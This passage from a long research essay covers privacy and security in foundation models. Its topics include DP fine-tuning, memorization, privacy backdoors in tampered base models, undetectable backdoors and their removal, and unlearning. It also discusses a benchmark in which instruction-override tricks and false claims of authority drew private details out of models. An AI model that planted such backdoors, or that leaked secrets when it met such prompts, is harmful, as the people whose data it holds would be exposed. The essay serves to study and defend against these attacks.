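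A hospital would still have to change the privacy unit from the training example to the patient. Li, Tramèr and colleagues protect one training example, but the patients in Ronaghi and colleagues' data have 14 notes each on average. The simple rule for groups multiplies ε by the number of notes, so ε = 3 per note becomes ε = 42 for a patient with 14 notes. Tighter accounting for DP-SGD would give a lower figure, but a hospital should choose the patient as the unit from the start.

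It should also choose a smaller δ. The 2021 experiments set δ to 1/(2N) for N examples, although it should be far below 1/N.

### Is the result really private?

*Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining* (Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini, 2022) is the best-known criticism of how people interpret this positive result, which Florian Tramèr also co-authored. The position paper argues that nobody should call a model "privacy-preserving" if only its fine-tuning was private.

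They point out that publicly accessible data can still be sensitive. A researcher may put a phone number on a paper so that readers can ask about the work, without agreeing to its use in a chatbot. Other people may post someone's details without permission. If the model later reveals these details, the developer can only reply that they were not in the data it had chosen to protect. Li, Tramèr and colleagues had themselves acknowledged the problem and recommended selecting public pretraining data more carefully.

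The position paper also questions whether the usual tests measure private learning. On ImageNet, the best private model without pretraining reached about 39% accuracy at ε = 8. A model pretrained on 4 billion web images reached 86.8% at ε = 1, about as good as a non-private model trained on ImageNet alone. But the web images may already have taught the model most of what the test requires. Another common test is to pretrain on ImageNet and fine-tune privately on CIFAR-10, even though every CIFAR-10 class also occurs in ImageNet.

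Sensitive data may be much less like web data. Tramèr and colleagues cite an image model that performed well on everyday pictures without fine-tuning but reached only 59.6% on a medical test, slightly better than guessing. Private fine-tuning helped on medical conversations in *PrivMedChat*, which partly answers this concern. The results don't show how much it would help with a hospital's own notes, which contain abbreviations and templates that are rare in public text.

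Another objection is that the best pretrained models are too large for users' own devices. A hospital that rents such a model must send its patients' details to another company, and differential privacy doesn't hide them from that company. This objection has weakened since 2022 because small models have improved. With suitable hardware, a hospital could itself run a 9-billion-parameter model like the one in Ronaghi and colleagues' study.

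### Does fine-tuning expose pretraining data?

Ordinary fine-tuning seems to make a model forget some of what it had memorized. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) tested StarCoder2-15B, a code-writing model, on samples of its pretraining data. The researchers could extract 54.9% of the samples before fine-tuning and 23.5% afterwards. Sometimes models forget much less. In the medical models that Li, Qian and colleagues studied, up to 87% of the text memorized in an earlier stage of training remained memorized after later fine-tuning.

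Data that a model no longer reproduces may still be recoverable. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on real people's email addresses and then on unrelated text. After the second stage, the models gave fewer addresses correctly. Fine-tuning them again, without any real private records, increased the share of correct addresses by 6 to 21 percentage points.

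A control experiment supports the conclusion that the models had retained the addresses. The same fine-tuning raised the share from 42% to 63% in a model that had seen the addresses, but produced no gain in a matching model that had not. Recovery was much weaker for random private facts than for email addresses, which often follow a pattern. The fine-tuning was a deliberate attack, although *Sleeping Secrets* presents its results as a risk of routine customization. The results therefore matter most for models that outsiders can fine-tune.

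Researchers dispute how much copyrighted text fine-tuning can bring back. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on some books, leading models could reproduce up to 85–90% of others. Cooper, who led the study that extracted *Harry Potter* from Llama, argues in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) that this measurement is invalid.

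The 85–90% figure counts any match of five words, while researchers usually require about 37 to rule out coincidence. It combines matches from 100 attempts per excerpt, so the models generated about 100 times as much text as the book contains. The prompts also included detailed summaries, which can reveal the original wording, and the study had no control experiment to measure how many matches would occur anyway. But Cooper accepts that some matches were hundreds of consecutive words long and are real extraction. Fine-tuning can therefore make models reproduce memorized passages from books, but these experiments don't show what share of each book the models had memorized.

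Fine-tuning can also make a model mishandle information it receives during use. *Privacy Collapse* (Goel, Emde and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless training data, such as emotional conversations or examples of helpful behaviour, can cause this. The fine-tuned models shared information inappropriately with other software and carried it from one context into another. Six models showed the problem while still scoring high on standard safety tests. At the hospital, one patient's details could appear in a letter about another. Differential privacy wouldn't prevent this, because the details come from the model's current input or stored memory, not its training data.

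### When the base model has been tampered with

The risks are greater if the supplier of the base model wants the hospital's data. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that an attacker can alter a model's parameters before release and later reconstruct individual fine-tuning examples. Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a different paper with the same main title, found that tampering also makes it much easier to tell whether a particular example was in the fine-tuning data.

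*Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested an attack on four open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The attacker tampered with a model before release and could later only query the fine-tuned version. In realistic conditions, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 user questions in the fine-tuning data word for word. With some advance knowledge of the data, the figure rose to 94.9%. The tampered models scored about as well as the originals on general tests, so a customer who checked only those scores would not notice the tampering.

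The attack works only if the developer fine-tunes the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which some common software does by default. Developers who need only the answers can switch this off, but a hospital that trains on whole notes can't, because it wants the model to learn the notes.

Differential privacy still holds when the base model is malicious, since the definition assumes nothing about the starting model. But the strength of the guarantee depends on ε. At ε = 8, including a record can make a result almost 3,000 times as likely. Developers often accept such values because known attacks achieve far less than the definition allows. Feng and Tramèr found that tampering with the base model brings attacks close to that limit, so loose guarantees are unsafe unless the developer trusts the base model. Zhang and colleagues tried private fine-tuning as a defence and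 could not stop their attack without a substantial loss of quality.

### Backdoors that testing cannot find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that no practical test can detect certain backdoors, so a hospital that tests a model before using it could still miss tampering. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite this result for their claim about companies that train models themselves.

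Let h be an honestly trained classifier and h̃ a version with a backdoor. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every tester T that runs in a reasonable (polynomial) time, the difference

|P[T(h) = 1] − P[T(h̃) = 1]|

is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/n as the security parameter n grows. A tester who can't do appreciably better than guessing also can't tell the two classifiers apart by their accuracy, so h̃ must be about as accurate as h.

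The theorem comes in two forms, which differ in what the tester can see. In the black-box form, the tester can try any inputs but can't inspect the model's parameters. This form covers every method of training a classifier and assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse and underlie most of cryptography.

The proof uses digital signatures, short codes that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The backdoored classifier behaves normally unless part of its input is a valid signature, which a tester without the key has almost no chance of producing. For example, a company that sells a bank a loan classifier could keep the key and tell paying applicants how to change the last digits of the amount they request to get approved. Even someone who sees the classifier's parameters can't find an input that triggers the backdoor,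 though they may notice the part that checks signatures.

In the white-box form, a tester who sees all the parameters and the training data still can't tell whether the network has a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved this only for certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first-layer parameters are random numbers that training doesn't change. The attacker replaces those numbers with others that look random but contain a hidden pattern, then trains the network honestly. For one type of network, detecting the pattern would require solving lattice problems, which cryptographers use to build encryption meant to withstand quantum computers.

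This form doesn't extend easily to language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the proof compares the backdoored parameters with a known random distribution, and a pretrained model's parameters don't follow one. Other researchers have extended white-box undetectability to some language models, but their construction relies on a cryptographic tool that is far too slow to use in practice.

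*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves that a backdoor in a network with many layers can be hard to detect even for a tester who can inspect all the weights. The proof requires a fixed random first layer that compresses n input numbers to m, and later layers that neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Anyone with the backdoor's key can change any input substantially while the output stays almost the same. Even with unlimited computing power, a tester's advantage in detecting the backdoor is at most about √(m/n), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 10,000 and m = 100, that is 0.1, where 0 means guessing and 1 means certainty. Language models normally train their first layer, so this theorem doesn't cover them either.

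Bogdanov and colleagues also report a weakness in the 2022 lattice-based construction that Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn pointed out to them. Someone without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as inputs made with the key, so the backdoor, though undetectable, gives its owner no special power.

Backdoors that outsiders plant by poisoning data are easier to recover in principle. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule for which inputs are triggers, a defender can learn that rule by repeating the training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model. In tests on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and unrecoverable.

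This result applies more directly than the 2022 theorem to attacks like those of Souly and colleagues, who planted backdoors with 250 documents. But the defender needs full access to the model and about as many labelled examples, including triggers, as the attacker used, and a hospital that has never seen an attack has no triggers to include.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing one's hands, which removes invisible germs and does no harm if there are none.

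Their method works when the correct answers follow a simple rule of a known kind. Suppose the right dose of a drug is proportional to body weight, and a hospital has bought a model that gives correct doses for almost all weights but a dangerous one at exactly 70 kg. To find the 70 kg dose, the hospital asks the model about two random weights instead. If the model gives 100 mg for 50 kg and 120 mg for 60 kg, a straight line through these points gives 140 mg for 70 kg. The backdoor affects few inputs, so random questions rarely trigger it. The hospital can repeat the procedure with other weights and take the median of the resulting 70 kg doses.

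Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove such results for answers close to linear functions, polynomials and some yes-or-no rules, including shallow decision trees. They need to know how the inputs are distributed, but all they assume about the purchased model is that it is accurate on average, which the buyer can check.

The basic method can reduce accuracy. For linear functions of n numbers, it guarantees an error of at most δ only if the original model is almost always accurate to within δ/(20n), so with 1,000 input numbers the guaranteed error bound is 20,000 times the original model's. A refined version does better when errors in the true data are not malicious.

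Nobody knows a comparably simple rule for the correct continuation of a text, so the method doesn't yet apply to language models. The 2022 paper analyses a different defence, which adds random noise to each input and averages the answers. This defence works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the amount of noise can plan for it.

Further training doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that anyone can rebuild a neural network, with one extra layer and a moderate increase in size, so that gradient descent never changes it. A hospital would notice if fine-tuning had no effect, but an attacker could presumably protect only the part that contains the backdoor.

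### One base for many applications

Someone who adopts another party's model therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing alone. In principle, a supplier could prove cryptographically that it followed an agreed training procedure. It would also have to prove that it generated its random numbers honestly, since tampering with them is enough to plant the white-box backdoors. Such proofs take much more computation than the training. They also help only when the buyer can specify the whole procedure, which a hospital that wants an existing foundation model can't do. The hospital has to decide which suppliers to trust and limit the damage a wrong answer could do, for example by having a doctor check every prescription.

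If 500 hospitals adapt the same base model, a backdoor in it reaches all of them. Bommasani and colleagues saw this danger in 2021, but they also saw an advantage in being able to put defences in one place. One team could remove duplicated personal data from the pretraining text or inspect the model more thoroughly than 500 hospitals could separately. The shared model also makes private fine-tuning practical for hospitals with too little data to train privately from scratch.

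This advantage depends on whether a defence survives adaptation. Differential privacy does, because once a developer has trained a base model privately, later changes to the model can't weaken the guarantee for the pretraining data unless they use those data again. *Privacy Collapse* shows that learned behaviour has no such protection. Corrections can also fail to reach everyone, because a company can replace a model on its own servers but can't repair copies that hospitals have already downloaded and fine-tuned.

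### Deleting data after training

If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital may want to remove their data from the finished model. *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) defines machine unlearning as removing the influence of chosen data while preserving the model's other abilities. Ideally, nobody could distinguish the resulting model from one trained without those data.

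The hospital can achieve this exactly for its own notes by deleting the patient's notes and fine-tuning the base model again on the rest. For a model with 9 billion parameters, one pass through the notes in Ronaghi and colleagues' study takes about 5 × 10¹⁹ operations, over 5,000 times fewer than VaultGemma's pretraining. The hospital could also collect deletion requests and retrain once a month.

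Removing someone from the pretraining data this way would mean repeating the pretraining, which the hospital can't do. Most unlearning methods therefore adjust the finished model so that it stops giving certain information. Researchers usually test them by asking about the removed data, but failing to get an answer is weak evidence of removal:

- A model can express the same fact in different words, so *Unlearning Imperative* (2025) warns that low similarity to the deleted text doesn't prove forgetting.
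- *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (2026) notes that a model may pass a standard test and still reveal the information when someone rephrases the question.
- *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) recovered supposedly removed information from the scores that a model gives to possible next words, without any further training.

Tests can also make unlearning look worse than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, found that some tests give the model so much new information that they may teach it the deleted facts again, and that results vary greatly between tasks. *Sleeping Secrets* avoids part of this problem by including a model that had never seen the addresses. There, one unlearning method greatly reduced how much the attack recovered, so unlearning can make extraction harder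 even if it doesn't remove everything.

Unlearning can also remove too much. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (2025) found that current methods often damage related knowledge and that standard tests miss the loss. A hospital that tried to make a model forget that a patient had a rare disease might also weaken the model's knowledge of the disease.

Many applications also keep information outside the model. Xu and colleagues conclude that tests of the model alone can't show that data are gone from connected databases, stored memories and later updates. If the hospital's system looks up old notes before it answers, a model that has perfectly unlearned the patient's details could still repeat them from the database.

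## Privacy and security when the future use is unknown

Unlike a hospital that fine-tunes a model, the company that trained the base model doesn't know who will use it or what for. This makes a guarantee harder to state and to meet. A privacy guarantee has to specify what information is sensitive, who might want it and what those people already know, all of which depend on the use.

### Useful data and outside knowledge

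In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they couldn't have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010) proved in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* that useful databases can't meet this standard in general, because people can combine what a database reveals with what they know from elsewhere.

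In their example, a person's exact height is sensitive, and a database gives the average height of women of each nationality. An attacker knows that Terry Gross, an American radio host, is two inches (about 5 cm) shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. Suppose the attacker knows only that this average is between 160 and 175 cm, so Gross could be anywhere from about 155 to 170 cm tall. If the database gives the average as 167 cm, the attacker can work out that Gross is about 162 cm tall.

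Differential privacy doesn't prevent this. If the database covers 10,000 Lithuanian women with heights between 100 and 220 cm, one woman's data can change the average by at most 0.012 cm. With ε = 1, noise of about 0.02 cm is enough to protect each woman in the database, and the attacker still learns Gross's height to within a fraction of a millimetre. Gross doesn't need to be in the database, so withholding her data wouldn't help her.

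The general proof uses the published answers as a key. Suppose the secret is the four bits 1011 and the database reveals four answers, 0110. Adding the two strings bit by bit, without carrying, gives 1101. Someone who has only 1101 learns nothing about the secret if the answers are unpredictable, but anyone who also has the answers can add them to 1101 in the same way and recover 1011.

The construction works if the answers are hard to guess in advance, the data almost always contain a secret of the right length, and the published results rarely reveal it on their own. For a secret of 20 bits, about 74 bits of unpredictability in the answers are enough. If each of the three ways the construction can fail has a probability of 1%, the attacker's chance of learning the secret is at least 97 percentage points higher with the database than without it. Noise in the answers doesn't prevent this,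 because a version of the construction based on error-correcting codes works with approximate answers.

Dwork and Naor call this attacker "arguably contrived", and few people would circulate a secret in such a form. But hints like the one about Gross are common. If someone knows that Ana lives opposite the oldest bakery in town, a language model trained on local history can supply the address even if its training data never mentions her. The more information a model contains, the more such hints it can complete, and its developer can't list them in advance.

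Dwork and Naor conclude that privacy should be relative. Differential privacy limits how much a person's own data can add to the risk, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will learn anything harmful about them.

### Facts about one person in other people's data

*No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (Kifer and Machanavajjhala, 2011) proves that no useful method can guarantee privacy without assumptions about how the data arise. A useful method's results must reliably distinguish between some pair of datasets. If the first dataset arises when Ana is ill and the second when she is well, the results reveal whether she is ill.

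For most data this world is absurd, but milder versions are common because people's records are often related. Suppose Ana has a disease so infectious that either all 40 people at her workplace have it or none do. A private count with ε = 0.1 lets Ana's own record change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 1.1. But her illness changes all 40 records, so it could change that probability by a factor of up to e⁴, or about 55.

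A definition called free-lunch privacy needs no assumptions. *Rethinking Disclosure Prevention with Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2023) shows that the definition limits what a result reveals about each record no matter how the records are related, whereas differential privacy does so only if the records are independent. But free-lunch privacy requires similar results on any two datasets, even two with nothing in common. With ε = 1, a model trained on the whole web would have to be almost indistinguishable from one trained on random letters.

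Researchers disagree about whether differential privacy implicitly assumes that records are independent. According to *Between Close Enough to Reveal and Far Enough to Protect* (2025), its original guarantees "are only meaningful for independent records". In *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017), Tschantz, Sen and Datta argue that it needs no such assumption, because it limits the effect of changing a person's record, not what others can infer about the person.

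Tschantz and colleagues give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who both join a survey about a genetic disease. Under differential privacy, changing Ada's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, whatever Byron's record contains. But changing Ada's genes would also change Byron's, and so both records, which could change the probability by a factor of as much as e^(2ε). Differential privacy thus protects secrets that come from a person, but not necessarily secrets about that person, a distinction they credit to Frank McSherry.

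This settles the mathematical dispute but not the practical problem, since people usually care about secrets about them, whoever wrote them down. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the examples of celebrity rumours, industrial secrets leaked by a careless employee, and the Golden State Killer, whom investigators identified from DNA evidence although they had no DNA record for him. If 20 colleagues write about Ana's illness and a developer trains with ε = 2 per user, the simple rule for groups allows their texts to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to e⁴⁰, or about 2 × 10¹⁷. To bring the total for their texts down to ε = 2, the developer would need ε = 0.1 per user.

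El-Mhamdi and colleagues want researchers to develop correlated differential privacy, which adjusts the noise to the relations between records. *Applications of Differential Privacy in Social Network Analysis* (2020) gives a simple case. Two people each have a number between 0 and 1, and if the first number rises by 1, the second rises by 0.5, so their sum rises by 1.5. Noise that would give ε = 1 for independent numbers gives ε = 1.5 here, which is a weaker guarantee. Restoring ε = 1 takes 1.5 times as much noise.

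When many records are related, the easiest approach is to multiply the noise by the number of related records, but *Correlated Data in Differential Privacy* (2020) warns that this may add too much noise. A more precise method gives each pair of records a coefficient for how strongly one depends on the other. If Ana's 20 colleagues each have a coefficient of 0.1, the noise has to be 3 times as large as for Ana's record alone, instead of 21 times.

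The developer has to know these coefficients. According to *Provable Privacy with Non-Private Pre-Processing* (2024), definitions of this kind usually require complete knowledge of how the records depend on one another, or of the process that produced them, and sometimes give vacuous guarantees. Under many of them, the guarantees for separate results also can't be combined into one overall guarantee, which is a serious drawback when training takes thousands of steps. *Improving Utility for Privacy-Preserving Analysis of Correlated Columns using Pufferfish Privacy* (2022) explains that one version, dependent differential privacy, does allow guarantees to be combined.

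A family tree might be enough to capture the relevant relations in a medical survey. Web text is much harder because those relations differ from secret to secret. Relatives matter for a genetic disease, co-workers for a trade secret and neighbours for an address. Nobody appears to have trained a large language model with a guarantee of this kind.

### What a representation reveals

A model turns each input into a representation, a list of numbers from which it computes its answer. Some systems have users send a representation instead of the original photo or text, so that the company running the service receives only what it needs. This protects users only if the representation contains little other information.

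Song and Shmatikov showed in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2020) that a model's representation of its input often contains more information than the model's task requires. For example, representations from a model trained to recognise gender also revealed race. Existing methods could remove the sensitive information only by making the model less accurate. Song and Shmatikov called such overlearning "intrinsic", but in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024), Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues point out that the evidence for this came from one task, one sensitive attribute and a few removal methods.

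Stadler and colleagues proved a more general limit. They measure a representation's usefulness as the factor by which it improves guesses about the task, so raising accuracy from 50% to 90% gives a usefulness of 1.8. They measure leakage as the factor by which the representation improves guesses about another attribute, made by someone who already knows the correct answer to the task. For some attribute, the leakage is at least as large as the usefulness.

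The theorem assumes that every input could have any of the possible answers, as when people disagree about whether a face is smiling. If the input fully determines the answer, a user can send only the answer, which reveals nothing else.

However, the attribute that leaks may be artificial. Suppose the representation is a model's prediction of whether a face is smiling, and it matches the human label for 90% of the faces with each label. Each face where the two match gets a random whole number from 1 to 9, and every other face gets the number 10. Someone who knows only the label can guess a face's number correctly 10% of the time, and someone who also knows the prediction can do so 20% of the time. This is a leak by a factor of 2, but the number is hardly sensitive. The theorem shows that some attribute must leak, but it doesn't show that the attribute will be a sensitive one such as race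 or health.

A more general representation necessarily leaks more information. If a representation of a job application can be used to answer any question about the application, anyone who obtains it can also find out whether the applicant mentioned an illness.

Lechner and colleagues proved a related limit for fairness in *Impossibility Results for Fair Representations* (2021). Their question was whether one party can design a representation so that every classifier that others later build on it will be fair. They considered two definitions of fairness:

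- Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions for each group. Apart from trivial cases, no representation can guarantee this once the population changes.
- Equalised odds requires equal error rates for each group. A representation can't guarantee this without taking the correct answers for the task into account, and except in trivial cases it can't do so for two different tasks while allowing accurate predictions in both.

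For example, a bank might sort applicants into two equally large categories, each half women. Any lending rule based only on these categories would accept men and women at the same rate. In another city, women might make up 80% of the first category and 20% of the second. A rule that lends only to the first category would accept 80% of women and 20% of men.

Demographic parity is exactly analogous to privacy as long as the sensitive attribute is known. In the first city, nobody can infer an applicant's sex from the category, so every lending rule approves men and women at equal rates. In the second city, both guarantees fail. Equalised odds has no such counterpart in privacy, because it depends on the correct answers to the later task.

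Differential privacy for training data holds however the model is later used, so the analogy doesn't extend to it. Lechner and colleagues' theorem therefore gives no reason to doubt that guarantee.

### Contextual integrity

Even a perfect list of sensitive facts wouldn't be enough to determine when a model should disclose them. According to the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, a disclosure is proper if it follows the norms of the setting in which someone shared the information. These norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. For example, a doctor may tell a specialist that a patient has HIV but may not tell the patient's employer.

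A developer who builds a system for one clinic can write down the clinic's privacy norms, but a general-purpose assistant may help both a doctor and an employer, and it often can't determine which norms apply.

Ganesh, More and colleagues argue in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) that research is ignoring this problem. They reviewed 31 papers on how to protect what people type into a chatbot. Over three quarters proposed a method for all uses, and more than half did not discuss its limitations. All 11 publicly available tools they found were also for general chatbot use.

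Three hypothetical users illustrate the difficulty of protecting privacy when the future use is unknown. One is planning for a marathon and can tolerate rough answers, but doesn't want targeted advertising. Another summarises confidential company reports and needs both accuracy and strong protection. The third wants to polish casual emails quickly. Removing names and other identifying words is fast and easy to understand, but an attacker can often use the remaining text to infer what was removed. Methods with stronger guarantees tend to be slower or less accurate.

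Ganesh, More and colleagues conclude that no single method can suit everyone. Their conclusion is a reasonable reading of current methods, but not an impossibility theorem. A tool could offer different settings, though users would have to know which one they need.

### A theorem about using secrets without revealing them

An AI agent that books flights has to enter a passport number without revealing it to whoever happens to be at the keyboard. Moon, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, present a theorem that no model can guarantee both if its only protection is instructions or training. It has two assumptions:

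1. At every position in an attack of N tokens, the probability of an event that triggers a leak is greater than some fixed number p, which is above zero.
2. If the model completes its task, such an event exists at some position.

The conclusion is that

P(leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This probability approaches 1 as the attack gets longer. Moon and colleagues support the first assumption by pointing out that softmax, which turns a model's scores into probabilities, gives every possible token a probability above zero. They support the second by arguing that a model can't use a secret without processing it internally, so an attacker can induce the model to reveal it.

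Whether the result matters in practice depends on p. The table shows the minimum probability of a leak.

| p | 1,000 tokens | 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

A probability above zero can still be negligible. For example, a random guess at a 128-bit encryption key has some chance of being right, but that doesn't make encryption useless.

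The assumptions are also doubtful. Softmax keeps each probability above zero, but not necessarily above a fixed p. If the probability at position t were 1 in 1,000t², the probabilities across all positions would add up to less than 0.2%, however long the attack. Many systems also choose only the most probable token, so an improbable one never appears. Moon and colleagues used this setting in their tests wherever they could.

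More importantly, the softmax argument also applies to a model that has never seen the passport number, because such a model could still produce the right nine digits by luck. The second assumption is meant to connect leaks with success at the task, but taken literally it already guarantees a leak whenever the model succeeds, so the formula adds nothing. The theorem is a weak basis for claiming that useful agents must reveal secrets.

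### What the benchmark found

Moon and colleagues also tested 22 models on 500 invented documents, such as identity cards, payslips and contracts. In one test, the model had to call a software tool with the right private details from a document. In a separate test with the same document, someone asked the model for one of those details, for example "What is the passport number?" The table gives some of the results.

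| Model | Tasks completed | Private details disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 76.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-5 | 72.2% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0% | 93.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 73.6% |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 33.6% | 61.6% |

Every model that completed more than 60% of the tasks disclosed the requested detail in over 73% of cases. Weaker models sometimes disclosed less, partly because they couldn't read the documents, especially when these were images.

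These figures overstate the problem, because the models had no instruction to keep anything private and the document was part of the user's own message. Under contextual integrity, answering someone who asks about a document they have just supplied would often be appropriate. Moon and colleagues still count every disclosure as a failure because the agent can't verify who is asking.

The tests with privacy instructions are more informative. Moon and colleagues tried four sets of instructions and, for some models, a fifth that they had automatically optimised for both privacy and task completion. Stricter instructions reduced disclosure but also the number of completed tasks, and no model did well on both. Explicit tricks, such as telling the model to ignore its instructions, were mostly less effective than asking directly, apparently because the models treated them as suspicious.

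Claims of authority worked better. GPT-5 disclosed private details 18.8 percentage points more often when the message described the user as authorised to see a company document than when it described the user as unauthorised. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the difference was 26.4 points, and its task completion rate was also 30 points higher. Contextual integrity recommends giving authorised people more information, but anyone can claim to be authorised. Most of these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer ones may follow privacy instructions better, but they can't verify a claim of identity from text alone either.

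### Why instructions and tests give no guarantee

A model can obey an instruction to withhold something and still reveal it. In *TUPLE-Bench*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested nine models that choose from a list of options and give each one a score. In one case, a dispatcher may learn that a parcel is late but not whether the cause was a missed transfer or a backlog. They told the models to select "withhold" instead of the cause. Two models did so in about 98% or more of their responses, yet the cause was recoverable from over 98% of them, usually because it had the highest score among the remaining options. A chatbot that returns only text doesn't expose such scores, but the experiment shows that counting refusals is a poor test of secrecy.

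Ordinary testing has a more basic limit, which is that it can cover only a tiny fraction of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. As with VaultGemma's memorization test, finding no leak in a million typical prompts still allows a leak rate of about 3 in a million, or 3,000 leaks in a billion queries. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who deliberately looks for unusual prompts.

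El-Mhamdi and colleagues give examples of systems that would pass a test on one phrase and fail on a similar one. YouTube searches for "climate change" returned scientific videos, but searches for "climate modification" returned mostly unscientific ones. TikTok removed the hashtag #StoptheSteal but missed #StoptheStealing. They also cite a report that 15% of each day's Google searches are new, so even a record of all past queries would miss many future ones. Developers should run tests to find faults, but tests can't establish that a general-purpose model has none.

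### Protection outside the model

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that developers should mostly look for protection outside the model. A phishing email, for example, may be an ordinary message about a deadline with a link to a malicious web page. The page is not in the model's input, so the model can prevent this use only by refusing to write emails at all. Email scanners and lists of dangerous links are better placed to stop the attack.

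Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they accept some exceptions, including the output of memorized copyrighted text. A memorized home address seems to be a similar exception. Like memorization, a backdoor is a fault in the model itself. Protection outside the model can limit the damage from such faults, but each method reduces the generality that makes a foundation model attractive.

A company can limit access to its model. If each attempt to extract a secret has a 0.01% chance of success, an attacker who can make 10,000 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding, while a limit of 100 attempts reduces this to 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor add that abuse is easier to recognise from hundreds of an account's queries than from a single one. However, limiting access means that people can't use the model anonymously or download it, and an attacker with many accounts may still get around the limit.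 A hospital that runs an open-weight model itself has to set its own limits.

Keeping secrets out of the model's input gives stronger protection. Moon and colleagues replaced private details with labels such as "buyer's tax number" and had the software tool insert the real values only after the model had chosen its action. When the researchers knew exactly where the private details were, models withheld them in at least 90% of cases and completed about as many tasks as before. Both results got worse when software had to find the details in an image. The method also requires someone to decide in advance what is private, and it rules out tasks that depend on the hidden value. An agent that receives only the label "date of birth" can book a ticket, but it can't determine whether the traveller qualifies for a child's fare unless another program checks this.

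Ganesh, More and colleagues recommend deploying separate models for separate tasks, which makes it possible to state who will use each model and which disclosures are proper. A hospital could use one model for billing and another for medical letters, and never give the billing model psychiatric notes. But neither model could combine information from both departments, and the hospital would have to maintain two systems. If both came from the same base model, they would still share its faults.

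A developer can also restrict the output to what a known use requires. In another test by Yang and colleagues, the cause of the delay was not among the options, and the attacker had to choose between two possible causes. The attacker guessed correctly 51–58% of the time from the selected category alone, and 63–75% of the time from the full output, which included scores. But the scores also improved later decisions in all 27 comparisons.

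Yang and colleagues therefore replaced the scores with standardised ones that led to the same decisions in 18 specified procedures. This made the causes harder to infer without increasing the cost of those procedures, although the decisions themselves could still reveal something. Costs are guaranteed to stay the same only for those 18 procedures, so a company that wanted to use the scores for anything else would have to work out new replacements.
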